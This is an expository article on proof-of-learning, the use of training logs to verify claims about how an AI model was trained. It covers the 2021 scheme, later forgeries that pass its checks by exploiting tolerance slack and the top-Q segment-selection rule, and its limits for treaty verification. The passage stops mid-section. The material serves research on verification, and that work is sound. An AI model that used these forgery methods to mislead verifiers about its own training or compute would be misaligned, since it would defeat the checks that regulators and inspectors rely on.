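# Broken proof-of-learning schemes and the verification of AI training claims

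## Training claims and what it means to prove one

Proof-of-learning is a method for using a saved log of a training run to show that a developer trained a machine-learning model as claimed. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) named the method and built its first working version in *Proof-of-Learning*. They intended it for settling who owns a model after someone has copied it, and for checking work that a company has outsourced to computers it does not control. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a variant for the much harder task of letting governments check whether other governments keep to an agreement on AI training. By then, researchers had forged logs that passed the original checks.

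A prover makes a claim about a training run and supplies the evidence. A verifier, which might be a court, a regulator or an international inspectorate, checks it.

### What a training run consists of

A neural network is a function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training is a search for good values of those numbers. It starts from random ones, usually drawn from a bell curve or a uniform range centred on zero. The training program then takes a small random batch of examples from the training data, measures how badly the network does on them (the loss), and works out for every weight which way a slight change would move the loss. That list of directions is the gradient. The program takes a small step against it:

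W_t = W_{t−1} − η × gradient

Here W_t is all the weights after step t, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The process then repeats with the next batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, called "stochastic" because the batches are chosen at random. Modern training uses more elaborate versions, some of which keep running totals alongside the weights, but each state still follows from the previous state, one batch and the settings.

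The chains are long even for toy models. Jia and colleagues trained one of their networks, an image classifier with roughly 270,000 weights, on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128. Each pass through the data took 390 steps, so the 200 passes they ran took 78,000.

The starting weights and batch order are random, so two teams that train the same design on the same data pass through different intermediate weights and finish with different final weights. Anyone who obtains the finished model has only the final weights. The team that trained it can also have intermediate weights, because developers routinely save checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at one moment, to resume after a crash or go back to a better version. The checkpoints, the data used at each step and the settings make up a training transcript.

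Provers rarely want to publish a transcript, because the weights and data are trade secrets. They can instead use cryptography to fix its contents without revealing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single character of the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same code. A commitment builds on this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a procedure that takes a message and a fresh random number and returns a short code. The procedure must be hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning that no one can feasibly open the same code to a different message later. In the paper's example, an insurer that has published a commitment to a model that passed an audit cannot later swap in another model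 without being detected.

A prover can commit to a forgery as easily as to an honest log, but it cannot revise what it committed to afterwards. The timing of the commitment therefore matters a great deal. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires the prover to commit to all its evidence before anyone draws the random numbers that decide which parts the verifier will check.

### Why honest repetitions differ

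One way to check a transcript is to load a checkpoint, repeat the logged steps, and see whether the result is identical to the next checkpoint. Even an accurate transcript usually fails this test, because computers round and the order of addition affects the rounded result. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. AI chips add many terms in parallel, and, as Su and colleagues explain, different chips combine them in different orders.

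The discrepancies are tiny at each step, but each one affects the steps after it. Jia and colleagues measured the resulting distance between models on a scale where 0 means identical weights and 1 is the distance between two models that separate parties trained from scratch. Repeating a single training step of the image classifier gave a distance of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, gave 0.955, so an honest rerun ended up nearly as far from the original as a model someone else had trained from scratch. Forcing the software to use repeatable operations cut the distance to 0.569, but it required much more computation and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

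These were small image models, so the figures should not be applied to today's largest systems. But any verifier who repeats logged steps (re-execution) has to work in short segments and accept some distance between the logged checkpoint and the recomputed one. That distance is the reproduction error, and the largest value the verifier will accept is the tolerance, written δ.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

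**"I did this much computation."** Existing rules rely on such claims. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the UK and the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A thief who copied a model wants to overstate the work they did, while a developer near a legal threshold wants to understate it. Proof-of-learning is aimed at the thief. It mainly requires that the expected cost of cheating be no lower than the expected cost of honest training, or E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A] in the notation of Jia and colleagues, where T is the honest trainer and A is the adversary. A spoof is a forged transcript that passes verification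 and violates this inequality.

**"I trained this model first."** The verifier of this claim must often choose between rival claimants. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a patent office or court has several transcripts for one model, and proposes a method that picks the one with the best score. An arms inspector has only one transcript and must decide whether to believe it.

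**"I used this data and no other."** *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets out the problem of verifying this claim and explains why it is stricter than the ownership problem. Someone hiding forbidden training data, such as a collection of software exploits, might willingly spend more than the honest run cost to produce a clean-looking transcript. Making cheating expensive therefore no longer protects the verifier, who needs cheating to be infeasible. The transcript looks the same as in the ownership problem, but the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about what a cheater wants, knows and can do, has changed. The "and no other" part of the claim is also hard to verify in full. Choi and colleagues concede that any check using much less computation than full retraining will almost certainly miss a lie about a handful of data points,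 and they aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction.

**"I ran nothing else."** A transcript cannot prove this claim, because an undeclared run has no transcript. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, splits verification into checking that declared uses of computing power are compliant and checking that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheat will exploit that part. A prover could hand over a flawless transcript of a modest run while doing a run a hundred times larger in the next building.

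Evidence that no hidden work took place has to come from outside the transcript. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verifying whether known computers are being used for a large training run as a policy goal in its own right. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the prover later show that its declared work matches. Other approaches monitor electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this and warns that a monitor that catches a planted example of hidden work can still miss other hidden work.

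Checking declared runs still helps to show that a forbidden run did not happen. Shavit's plan does this partly by proving which other runs did happen, so that the chips' time is accounted for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites earlier research in which estimates of hidden computation from power draw become much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work.

### Three kinds of assurance

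Once a training claim is clear, a verifier can gain confidence in it in quite different ways. Much of the confusion about whether proof-of-learning "works" comes from expecting one method to give the kind of assurance that another gives.

Re-execution within a tolerance is the most direct way to check a training claim. The verifier loads the logged checkpoint W_t, performs the next k steps with the logged data and settings to obtain W′_{t+k}, and accepts the segment if the distance between W′_{t+k} and the logged W_{t+k} is at most δ. To reduce computation, the verifier checks only a selection of segments. A pass shows that those segments are reproducible to within δ. Concluding that the prover did the training also requires assuming that nobody can fabricate a passing segment with less computation than training would take. In the 2021 scheme, that assumption rested on analysis and experiments,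 without a formal security proof.

A statistical test looks for features that honest transcripts have and forged ones tend to lack. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. For a training example d and weights W, they compute the average loss on unseen data minus the loss on d. In an honest transcript, this difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. The test takes little enough compute to run on every segment. However, Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show all the expected signs of training on the declared data and still have trained on undeclared data.

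A cryptographic proof establishes an exact mathematical statement, such as that the weights behind one commitment came from running a given program on the data behind another. Such proofs are complete, meaning that an honest prover always convinces the verifier, and sound, meaning that nobody with feasible computing power can prove a false statement except with negligible probability. If the underlying mathematical assumptions hold, soundness covers even cheats that nobody has thought of yet, whereas the evidence for re-execution and statistical tests covers the cheats their designers tried. A zero-knowledge proof of training also keeps the weights and data secret. However, Liu and Sharma still describe such methods as usually too slow to be practical.

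### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can accept a forged transcript (false acceptance) or reject an honest one (false rejection). Under Choi and colleagues' definition, a valid protocol must accept honest provers with high probability and reject every feasible forgery with high probability.

When a verifier checks a proof by re-execution, raising the tolerance δ causes fewer honest provers to fail but makes forgery easier. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, argue that no one can currently set δ optimally, because there is no precise model of how hardware noise affects the course of training.

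A verifier that checks only a sample of segments can miss a forgery. Suppose it checks 20 segments, picked at random from a long run, and every falsified segment fails when checked. If a tenth of the segments are falsified, the forgery passes with probability 0.9^20, about 12%. If only one segment in a hundred is falsified, it passes about 82% of the time. Checking more segments catches more forgeries, but it also gives an honest prover more chances to fail. If an honest segment fails once in 200 tries and a single failure is enough to reject the transcript, the same 20 checks reject an honest prover in nearly one case in ten. In an ownership suit that might mean a second hearing, but under a treaty it could mean accusing a state that had kept its word.

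False rejection is also easier to measure than false acceptance. Researchers can train honestly on a range of machines, replay the training, and count the failures. Su and colleagues did this on ten types of chip, reusing one calibrated limit across different data, settings and verifier hardware, and found an average false rejection rate of 0.055%, with a worst case of 1.1%. False acceptance depends on attacks that may not have been tried yet. They report that none of the attacks they ran against their scheme succeeded, but this does not rule out success by other attacks. They also state that the scheme does not aim to detect deviations too small to show up clearly in the gradients. Much of the history of proof-of-learning consists of attacks that the designers had not tested.

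### Five years of schemes and breaks

The original scheme appeared in 2021. That August, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported forgeries that took significantly fewer resources than honest training, contradicting the assumption that knowing the finished model and its data gives a cheat no useful advantage. A year later Fang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original scheme, found that those forgeries depended on the verifier choosing lenient settings. They then produced more general forgeries that took even fewer resources and exploited the scheme's tolerance for noise. They concluded that no provably robust version was possible without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

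Choi and colleagues responded in 2023 with a set of tests that caught every attack published by then. They described the tests as heuristics and hoped others would attack them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, still listed resistance to forgery as unsolved. In October 2024, Chang and colleagues complained that simple ideas kept breaking schemes first thought secure. They broke a recent statistical scheme themselves and offered a replacement.

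In June 2026 Su and colleagues reported that three earlier methods, including the 2021 scheme and the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues, each failed in at least one setting against an attacker who knew how the method worked. In July Luck and colleagues examined nine papers on privacy-preserving audits of models, most of them using cryptographic proofs, and judged six at least partly vulnerable. The proofs covered a model's behaviour only on one fixed set of test data, though people had assumed they covered more; the cryptography itself was not broken. In September Liu and Sharma published the newest repair, which combines a signed chain of hashes with occasional replays. Under stated assumptions, they prove a limit on a cheat's chance of success.

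Small academic teams have repeatedly broken proof-of-learning schemes, which gives anyone hoping to verify an AI treaty reason for concern. Shavit's proposal relies on a relative of proof-of-learning and is meant to withstand government hackers. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an unsolved research problem. Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaty verification needs most and that are least mature. A state with a great deal to hide might also be able to break these schemes. Whether it could depends on which assumptions the academic teams broke, and on whether an inspectorate with legal powers over the prover would have to make the same ones.

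## Proof-of-learning: re-running part of a training log

A thief who copies a finished model does not get the intermediate weights from its training run, and because of rounding noise nobody can work them out in advance. Jia and colleagues treat these weights as secret information and build a proof of training from them. They took the idea from proof-of-work, in which a computer has to solve a puzzle before, say, a mail server accepts its message. The puzzle's only purpose is to require a lot of computation. In proof-of-learning, that computation is the training, which the developer had to do anyway, so the scheme only adds the job of keeping a log.

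### What the scheme is for

In an ownership dispute, the developer is the prover and a court or other arbitrator is the verifier. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) compare owning a model to owning a car. A person owns a car because they spent money on it, and by the same reasoning a developer owns a model because they spent computation on it. The log is evidence of that computation.

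Developers could already recognise a stolen model by watermarking it, which means training it to respond in an unusual way to a few secret inputs. But watermarking changes the training and makes the model somewhat less accurate, and a thief may be able to remove the watermark. Proof-of-learning doesn't change the training, but a proof covers only one exact set of weights. If a thief trains a new model to imitate the original's answers, the owner cannot use the log to connect the two.

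The scheme can also be used to check outsourced training. A developer may spread training over many hired machines, each of which trains on a few batches and returns updated weights. A faulty or hostile machine can return wrong weights and spoil the run. In this setting, the hired machine is the prover and the developer is the verifier. Jia and colleagues develop their threat model for the ownership case and treat outsourcing as similar.

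They set two conditions on cost, counting storage as well as computation. Besides E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A], which means that cheating may not cost less than honest training, they require that checking not cost more than training:

E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T]

Here C_V is the verifier's cost. The condition on checking is generous, since a verifier who repeated the entire run would still meet it.

They also list six goals:

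- Correctness: a proof from an honest run should pass with high probability.
- Security: the verifier should detect a cheaper-than-honest forgery with high probability.
- Efficient verification: checking should ideally take less computation than training, and it should work even if the verifier uses different hardware.
- Generality: the method should suit models of different kinds and sizes.
- Limited overhead: making the proof should add little to the cost of training.
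- Conciseness: the proof should be small relative to the number of training steps, and ideally of constant size.

The scheme falls short of the ideal of constant size, because the log grows with every checkpoint the prover saves.

### What goes into the log

Jia and colleagues define a proof as four ordered sets, (W, I, H, A):

- W holds the model's weights, which the prover saves once every k steps. The number k is the checkpointing interval.
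- I holds the data indices, which identify the training examples in each batch.
- H holds a signature of each batch, in practice a hash of its contents.
- A holds auxiliary information, such as the learning rate at each step, the design of the network, the loss and the optimiser (the variant of gradient descent that turns gradients into weight changes).

The training program fills in the sets as it runs. At the end, the prover encrypts the whole log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it and a thief can't copy the proof. The prover then signs the encrypted log with its own private key, which lets anyone confirm who produced it, and publishes the result with a timestamp or on a public ledger. The timestamp prevents a thief from republishing the proof and claiming to have been first.

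The prover does not have to publish its training data. Jia and colleagues allow lazy verification, in which the prover publishes hashes of the data instead and hands over particular batches if the verifier asks for them. The hashes stop a prover who has published an invalid log from later searching for data that would make it appear valid.

Lazy verification protects the data less than it seems to. If the verifier checks Q segments of k steps in each of E epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), and an epoch has S steps, then the share of the dataset the verifier can expect to see is

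1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

The image classifiers in the paper were trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. A verifier who repeats one step per epoch sees about 40% of the training data, and one who repeats ten sees more than 99%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that sharing data with the verifier may be undesirable. They suggest using multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let parties compute jointly on data without revealing it to each other, though this would add overhead.

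### How the verifier checks the starting weights

The verifier confirms the signature, decrypts the log and first checks the starting weights. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model a little further, log that training honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky starting point.

If the prover says that training started from random weights, the verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS test) to check whether each layer's weights fit the distribution they supposedly came from. For each value x, the verifier compares the fraction of the layer's weights below x with the fraction expected under the claimed distribution. The largest gap gives a p-value, which is the probability that weights drawn from that distribution would show a gap at least that large. The verifier rejects the proof if any layer's p-value falls below a cutoff. The prover must pick the distribution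 from a public list of well-known ones, so a cheat cannot invent one to fit stolen weights.

The test is very sensitive. Jia and colleagues ran it on two networks with a cutoff of 0.01. ResNet-20, the classifier with 270,000 weights, failed after seven training steps on average. At that point it classified 10.5% of pictures correctly, barely better than guessing among its 10 classes. ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on a 100-class task, failed after one step.

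The test of starting weights may reject too many honest provers. ResNet-20 has 20 layers of weights, and if each has a 1% chance of failing by chance, at least one fails in about 18% of honest runs (1 − 0.99^20). Jia and colleagues recommend a stricter cutoff only when the starting weights of different layers depend on one another, but the problem also arises when layers are independent. A verifier can easily fix it by dividing the cutoff by the number of layers.

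Most developers start from a model that somebody has already trained, rather than from random weights. The prover then has to supply a separate, previously published proof for the starting weights. That proof may rest on an earlier one, and so on back to a random start, which Jia and colleagues call a chain of trust. The verifier keeps a record of proofs it has already accepted, so most links require only a lookup. But the acceptance probabilities multiply along the chain. If each honest proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of five passes only 77% of the time. Jia and colleagues wrote that this limits the method for very long chains, and that nobody yet had practical experience of how much.

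### How the verifier picks segments and repeats them

The verifier chooses which segments to repeat by measuring the distance between each checkpoint and the next, which requires no training. Under the top-Q rule, it repeats the segments with the Q largest distances in each epoch.

The verifier checks the largest updates because honest ones tend to be small. A developer who takes big steps overshoots good values of the weights, so a big jump in the log is suspicious. Jia and colleagues tested this on a log that joined two honestly trained but unrelated stretches, with a single false jump where they met. The jump was about as large as the distance between two models that separate parties had trained from scratch, and far larger than any honest update. Checking only the largest step in each epoch was enough to find it. Checking the same number of steps at random would have given the verifier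 a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

Jia and colleagues recognised that the rule might fail against a cheat who knew Q. They suggested using a larger Q, adding random checks, or periodically testing the logged models' accuracy. Fang and colleagues later showed that the rule does fail, because a cheat can control which updates the verifier selects.

The verifier obtains the data for each segment it has picked and checks that they match the published hashes. It then re-runs the k steps and accepts the segment if d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ.

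Here d is a distance between two sets of weights. Jia and colleagues use four: the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding weights, the straight-line distance, the largest single difference, and a measure based on the angle between the two sets treated as vectors. If d exceeds δ for any segment, the verifier rejects the entire proof.

The probability of accepting an honest proof is therefore a product with one factor for each of the E × Q checks. With 200 epochs and Q = 1, there are 200 factors. To reject fewer than 1% of honest provers, the verifier needs to raise the tolerance δ until an honest segment exceeds it less than about once in 20,000 attempts.

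### How much honest repetitions drift

The scheme can work only if there is a clear gap between the error of an honest repetition and the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues call the distance between unrelated models d_ref, and it is the distance that counts as 1 in their measurements. They estimated it by training the same network on the same data from different starting weights and with the batches in a different order. In straight-line distance, the errors for ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 compare as follows:

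| | ResNet-20, 10 classes | ResNet-50, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one step | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Repeating the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Repeating the whole run with repeatable operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

For both networks, the gap between one step and a whole run is several hundredfold. Forcing the software to use repeatable operations helped ResNet-20 somewhat but did nothing for ResNet-50, probably because most of the randomness in ResNet-50 came from something those operations do not control, according to Jia and colleagues.

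Segments of intermediate length give intermediate errors. With an interval of a full epoch, or 390 steps, the error for ResNet-20 was still below the 0.569 measured over the whole run with repeatable operations, which also slow training and reduce accuracy. The learning rate made little difference until it reached 1, where training itself becomes unstable.

The tolerance δ must lie above the largest honest error and below d_ref, which leaves a wide range. In their plain-language account of the scheme, Jia and colleagues put δ about two orders of magnitude below d_ref. In the paper, they propose the average size of a few training updates as a rule of thumb, and add that a law could prescribe acceptable ranges. They advise calibrating δ before each verification, because it depends on the hardware, the network, the data, k and the training settings.

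These choices can differ widely. For ResNet-20, d_ref was 71.4 in straight-line distance, so a tolerance two orders of magnitude lower would be about 0.7. The code Jia and colleagues released uses a default of 10, which is 14% of d_ref. Its default for the angle-based measure is about 1% of the corresponding d_ref. So two verifiers who follow the published scheme could disagree about the same log. Fang and colleagues later traced some of their forgeries to the slack the tolerance allows.

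### What a check costs

Training for 200 epochs of 390 steps takes 78,000 steps. Suppose the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and the verifier checks the largest update in each epoch (k = 100 and Q = 1). The prover stores 780 checkpoints. ResNet-20 has 270,000 weights, which take 4 bytes each in the usual format, so one checkpoint is about 1.1 MB and the log is about 840 MB. The verifier repeats one 100-step segment in each epoch, for a total of 20,000 steps, or 26% of the training.

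Other values of k give the following, with Q still at 1:

| k | Checkpoints | Size of log | Steps the verifier repeats | Share of data the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 (0.3%) | 40% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 (2.6%) | 99% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 (26%) | practically all |
| 390 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 (100%) | all |

The number of checkpoints multiplied by the number of repeated steps is the same in every row, because k cancels out and the product is always E²SQ. Checkpointing less often therefore reduces the prover's storage but increases the verifier's computation by the same factor.

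Jia and colleagues note that developers commonly save a checkpoint at the end of each epoch anyway, so a log with one checkpoint per epoch needs no additional storage, and its reproduction errors are still acceptable. This advantage is weaker than it looks, because such a log has only one segment per epoch, so the verifier repeats the whole run and the top-Q rule saves no computation. Raising Q also adds a lot of computation when an epoch has few segments. At k = 100 an epoch contains fewer than four, so the defaults in the released code, k = 100 and Q = 2, have the verifier repeat about half of the training.

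The verifier can run all 200 segments at the same time on different machines because each starts from its own logged checkpoint, whereas the trainer had to take the steps in order.

The storage figures above count only the weights, as the paper's formula does (ES/k times the size of one checkpoint). Many optimisers also keep running totals that influence the next step, and the verifier cannot repeat a segment accurately without them. The code that Jia and colleagues released saves these totals along with the weights. For ResNet-20 it saves one total per weight, so the log in the example takes about 1.7 GB instead of 0.84 GB. Storing each weight in 2 bytes instead of 4 halves the weights' share of the log, and Jia and colleagues report that the loss of precision adds very little error.

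Jia and colleagues list the storage requirement among the scheme's limitations. Storing a short, ordinary hash of each checkpoint instead of its weights would save space but prevent approximate comparison, because the verifier's recomputed weights differ slightly from the logged ones and so produce a completely different hash. Jia and colleagues mention hashes that give similar codes for similar inputs, but leave the design of a suitable one to later research.

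Storage is still a problem in more recent papers. *SciCheck* (2026) measured 3.8 GB for a network of only 500,000 weights when the prover keeps every checkpoint until verification. Committing to the log one epoch at a time reduced this by a factor of 5 to 17. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes saving only some checkpoints and recomputing the others from the nearest saved state, which again reduces storage but adds computation.

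A much larger model, with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, takes 2 TB per checkpoint, so 780 checkpoints would fill about 1,560 TB before counting any running totals. That much storage is expensive but possible for a company that can afford such a run. Repeating the computation is harder. If a run cost $100 million, repeating 26% of it would cost about $26 million. Choosing Q segments "per epoch" also makes little sense for large language models, which usually train on most of their data only about once. A verifier would need some other unit, and the 2021 experiments, which ran for 200 epochs, give little guidance on which one to use.

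### What Jia and colleagues proved and what they tested

The cheat in the paper's threat model knows a lot. They have the finished weights, the design of the network, the loss, the optimiser and the settings, and they can read and alter the training data. They do not have the randomness of the original run, meaning its starting weights, batch order and hardware noise. Jia and colleagues consider four things such a cheat might try:

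- Retraining-based spoofing aims to recreate the honest trainer's log exactly.
- Stochastic spoofing aims for a different log that is nevertheless valid for the same model.
- Structurally correct spoofing aims for a log that is invalid but passes the checks.
- Distillation-based spoofing aims for a valid log of a modified model that performs as well as the original.

The proof-of-learning scheme comes with a theorem against spoofing by retraining. The theorem covers a training step with an added term z_t for the noise from hardware and software at step t, and it assumes that the noise at every step is independent and follows the same distribution. The next state of training then depends only on the current state and not on earlier ones. The entropy of training, which measures how much information it takes to say which of the possible paths the run followed, grows by the same amount at each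 step, so after T steps it has grown T times as much as after one. Since entropy is a logarithm, the number of possible paths grows exponentially, and a cheat who retrains from the same starting point has practically no chance of following the original path. For the same reason, an honest verifier cannot repeat a whole run and has to check it in short segments.

The theorem covers only cheats who need the exact original path. It does not rule out stochastic or structurally correct spoofing, where any path that passes is enough. Noise makes the honest trainer's path hard to guess, but it also means the verifier needs a tolerance. Jia and colleagues expect that better control of randomness could remove most of the noise, which would make the scheme easier to use. The batch order and starting weights would still be secret, but the proof of growing entropy would no longer apply.

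Against stochastic spoofing, "Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" relies mainly on the conjecture that working backwards from a finished model takes at least as much computation as training it. The paper does not prove this, but it does prove a weaker, related result, that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one. Its experiments were consistent with the conjecture. On a small digit-recognition network, working backwards took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training. On the two ResNets, it gave errors of 0.048 and 0.016, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps, and the starting weights it produced generally failed the KS test.

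Jia and colleagues based their case against structurally correct spoofing on experiments, mainly the test with the two joined stretches. They also argued that steering training towards the stolen weights would require an unusual loss function, which the verifier would not accept. For distillation-based spoofing they pointed to the KS test, because a thief who trims or adjusts a stolen model still has to start the log from some set of weights, and the stolen weights do not look random.

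In these experiments, the scheme's own designers tried particular strategies on small image classifiers, and those strategies failed. *Verde* (2025), which proposes a different way to check outsourced machine learning, describes proof-of-learning as a heuristic that gives up the formal guarantees of cryptographic proofs for efficiency.

Fang and colleagues later pointed out that a verifier relies on two separate assumptions: that every logged update is a real training step, and that nobody who starts from the finished model can produce such a log with fewer resources than training takes. To check the first, the verifier in the 2021 paper re-runs the segments selected by the top-Q rule and accepts differences within a tolerance it has to choose. The paper supports the second with the conjecture and the experiments.

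## Two assumptions that failed: repeatable steps and a representative sample

All seven inventors of proof-of-learning are also authors of *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, the 2022 paper that did the scheme the most damage. In it, Fang and colleagues ask what has to be true before a verifier who repeats some logged steps can conclude that every step in the log is real training. They identify two assumptions. Reproducibility means that an honest step comes out almost the same when someone repeats it, with an error below a limit the verifier can set. Representativeness means that the steps the verifier repeats can stand in for the ones it skips. Neither assumption held for the 2021 scheme. (A third, that nobody can cheaply construct a genuine training history from the finished weights, concerns a different part of the scheme and has fared better.)

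Zhang and colleagues had already exploited the tolerance to forge proofs that passed verification and took less compute than training. Fang and colleagues forged proofs with far less compute than that by exploiting either the tolerance or the rule for choosing which steps to check.

### One tolerance for the whole run

The reproducibility assumption says that there is a bound δ such that

‖W_{t+1} − Ŵ_{t+1}‖ ≤ δ for every step t

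where W_{t+1} is the logged state and Ŵ_{t+1} is what the verifier gets by repeating the step with the same weights, data and settings. Read literally, this is hard to violate, because any finite run has a largest error and δ can be set to that. The difficulty is that δ also has to be small enough to keep forgeries out.

The 2021 scheme uses the same δ for every step of a training run, in line with Jia and colleagues' assumption that the noise at every step follows one distribution. Fang and colleagues, most of them the same people, call this assumption an oversimplification. The 2021 paper already contained reasons to doubt it. The verifier has to calibrate δ afresh for each proof because the error depends on factors such as the training settings, and some of these factors also change during a run. Developers commonly vary the learning rate, which is why the log records it for every step,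 and the weights are different at every step.

Suppose honest errors reach 0.5 early in a run and only 0.05 later on. To accept honest provers, a verifier has to set δ above 0.5, ten times looser than the later steps need. A δ of 0.06 would catch more forged steps late in the run but reject every honest prover early on. No single δ works for both stretches, and repeating more steps doesn't help. Fang and colleagues' tolerance-based forgeries passed even when the verifier repeated every update in the log.

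The verifier also depends on the prover when it calibrates δ. In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, a blog post that preceded the 2022 paper, Fang, Jia and colleagues point out that the verifier chooses δ to suit the settings the prover reports, and that the protocol cannot verify that those settings are right. Jia and colleagues required the training algorithm to come from an accepted list, but that list doesn't restrict the numbers a prover feeds into the algorithm.

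### The dispute over the first attack

Fang and colleagues accept Zhang and colleagues' conclusion but think the evidence for it was weak. Their main complaint is that Zhang and colleagues let the forger choose the checkpointing interval k, the number of training steps between checkpoints, when the verifier should choose it. With a longer interval, an honest repetition drifts further, so the verifier has to allow more tolerance. When Fang and colleagues shortened the interval from 100 steps to 10 on the 100-class image task, the forgery no longer worked. On this view, Zhang and colleagues had broken a carelessly configured version of the scheme.

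This is good advice for verifiers but less convincing as a criticism of Zhang and colleagues. The 2021 paper never gives the verifier control of k. It lists k as an input to the prover's procedure and says that the choice of k "is immaterial" for an honest prover. The attack worked at k = 100, which is the default in the released code and stricter than the one checkpoint per epoch that the paper allows to save storage. Using k = 10 instead would also multiply the prover's storage by ten.

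In the blog post, Fang and colleagues also object that Zhang and colleagues seem to have created and checked their proofs on the same machine, which a real forger could not count on. They guessed this from a graph because they did not yet have the code. The honest reproduction errors that Zhang and colleagues reported were about ten times smaller than those in the 2021 paper, where the prover and the verifier used different machines.

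They also object that Zhang and colleagues let the forger know δ, which they say a verifier has no reason to reveal. But the threat model in their own paper also lets the forger know δ, along with Q and the rule for selecting updates. A scheme meant for courts or regulators should assume that the forger knows δ. Jia and colleagues had suggested that a law might prescribe the range of δ, which a forger could then look up.

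The blog post concludes that the problems are easy to address if the prover timestamps the proof and publishes hashes of its training data instead of the data itself. These measures might well have stopped Zhang and colleagues, whose method needed the data, but they would not have stopped the forgeries in the 2022 paper, which did not need it.

### The smallest tolerance that would do

One δ for the whole run may be too crude. A verifier could instead set a separate tolerance for each step, as small as possible without rejecting honest provers. Fang and colleagues prove that such a tolerance exists.

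The argument starts from a single checkpoint. If honest trainers repeated the next step from that checkpoint many times, noise would scatter their updates around an average. The verifier accepts any update inside a ball of radius δ around that average. The share of honest updates it accepts is the true positive rate, which should be at least some target τ, such as 99.99%. This share rises smoothly from zero at radius zero towards 100% as the ball grows, so it equals τ at some radius. More than one radius might do this, but Lemma 1 in the paper shows that there is always a smallest, which is the optimal tolerance for that step.

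The proof requires honest updates to follow a continuous distribution, so that no single value has positive probability. This is an idealisation, because weights in a computer can take only finitely many values. It matters little, since a smallest radius that accepts at least τ exists even without this assumption. The result also holds for other distance measures, including all four that Jia and colleagues used.

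A companion result, Lemma 2, deals with forgeries. If the verifier is willing to accept at most a share λ of forged updates, there is a largest tolerance that keeps to this limit. The verifier then has two numbers for each step:

- the smallest tolerance that accepts enough honest updates;
- the largest tolerance that rejects enough forged ones.

If the largest error from honestly repeating a step exceeds the smallest error a forger can achieve, no tolerance can accept all honest steps and reject all forged ones, so checking by distance can't work at that step. Otherwise the verifier should set the tolerance at the largest honest error, since anything looser only helps forgers.

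Lemma 2 is harder to justify than Lemma 1 because it assumes that forged updates at each checkpoint follow some distribution, as honest ones do. Honest noise comes from hardware and software, which don't respond to the verifier's choices, but a forger can pick a method after learning the tolerance. So a verifier can estimate the second number only for forgeries it already knows about.

In practice, the verifier cannot calculate even the first number. It would need the average and the spread of honest updates at that particular checkpoint, on the hardware and software the prover used, but it has only one logged update. Measuring the spread by repeating segments would take too much computation at the error rates it needs. With 200 checks, the 2021 scheme can tolerate only about one honest failure in 20,000 attempts, so the verifier should expect to repeat a segment 20,000 times to observe even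 one. For 200 segments of a single step each, that makes 4 million steps, or about fifty times the whole training run. Even then, the measurements would come from the verifier's machines, which may differ from the prover's.

The alternative is a formula that predicts the noise from the weights and settings. Nobody has one, and Fang and colleagues list finding it as an open problem. They also leave open whether a forger could still get past the optimal tolerance if someone found it. Lemma 1 guarantees only that no smaller tolerance accepts as many honest steps.

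### Scaling the tolerance to the update

Fang and colleagues offer a partial repair based on the direction of an update. Training works despite hardware noise, so the noise can't be changing the direction of updates very much. An update in the opposite direction would make the model worse. An honest repetition should therefore agree with the logged update in direction and roughly in size.

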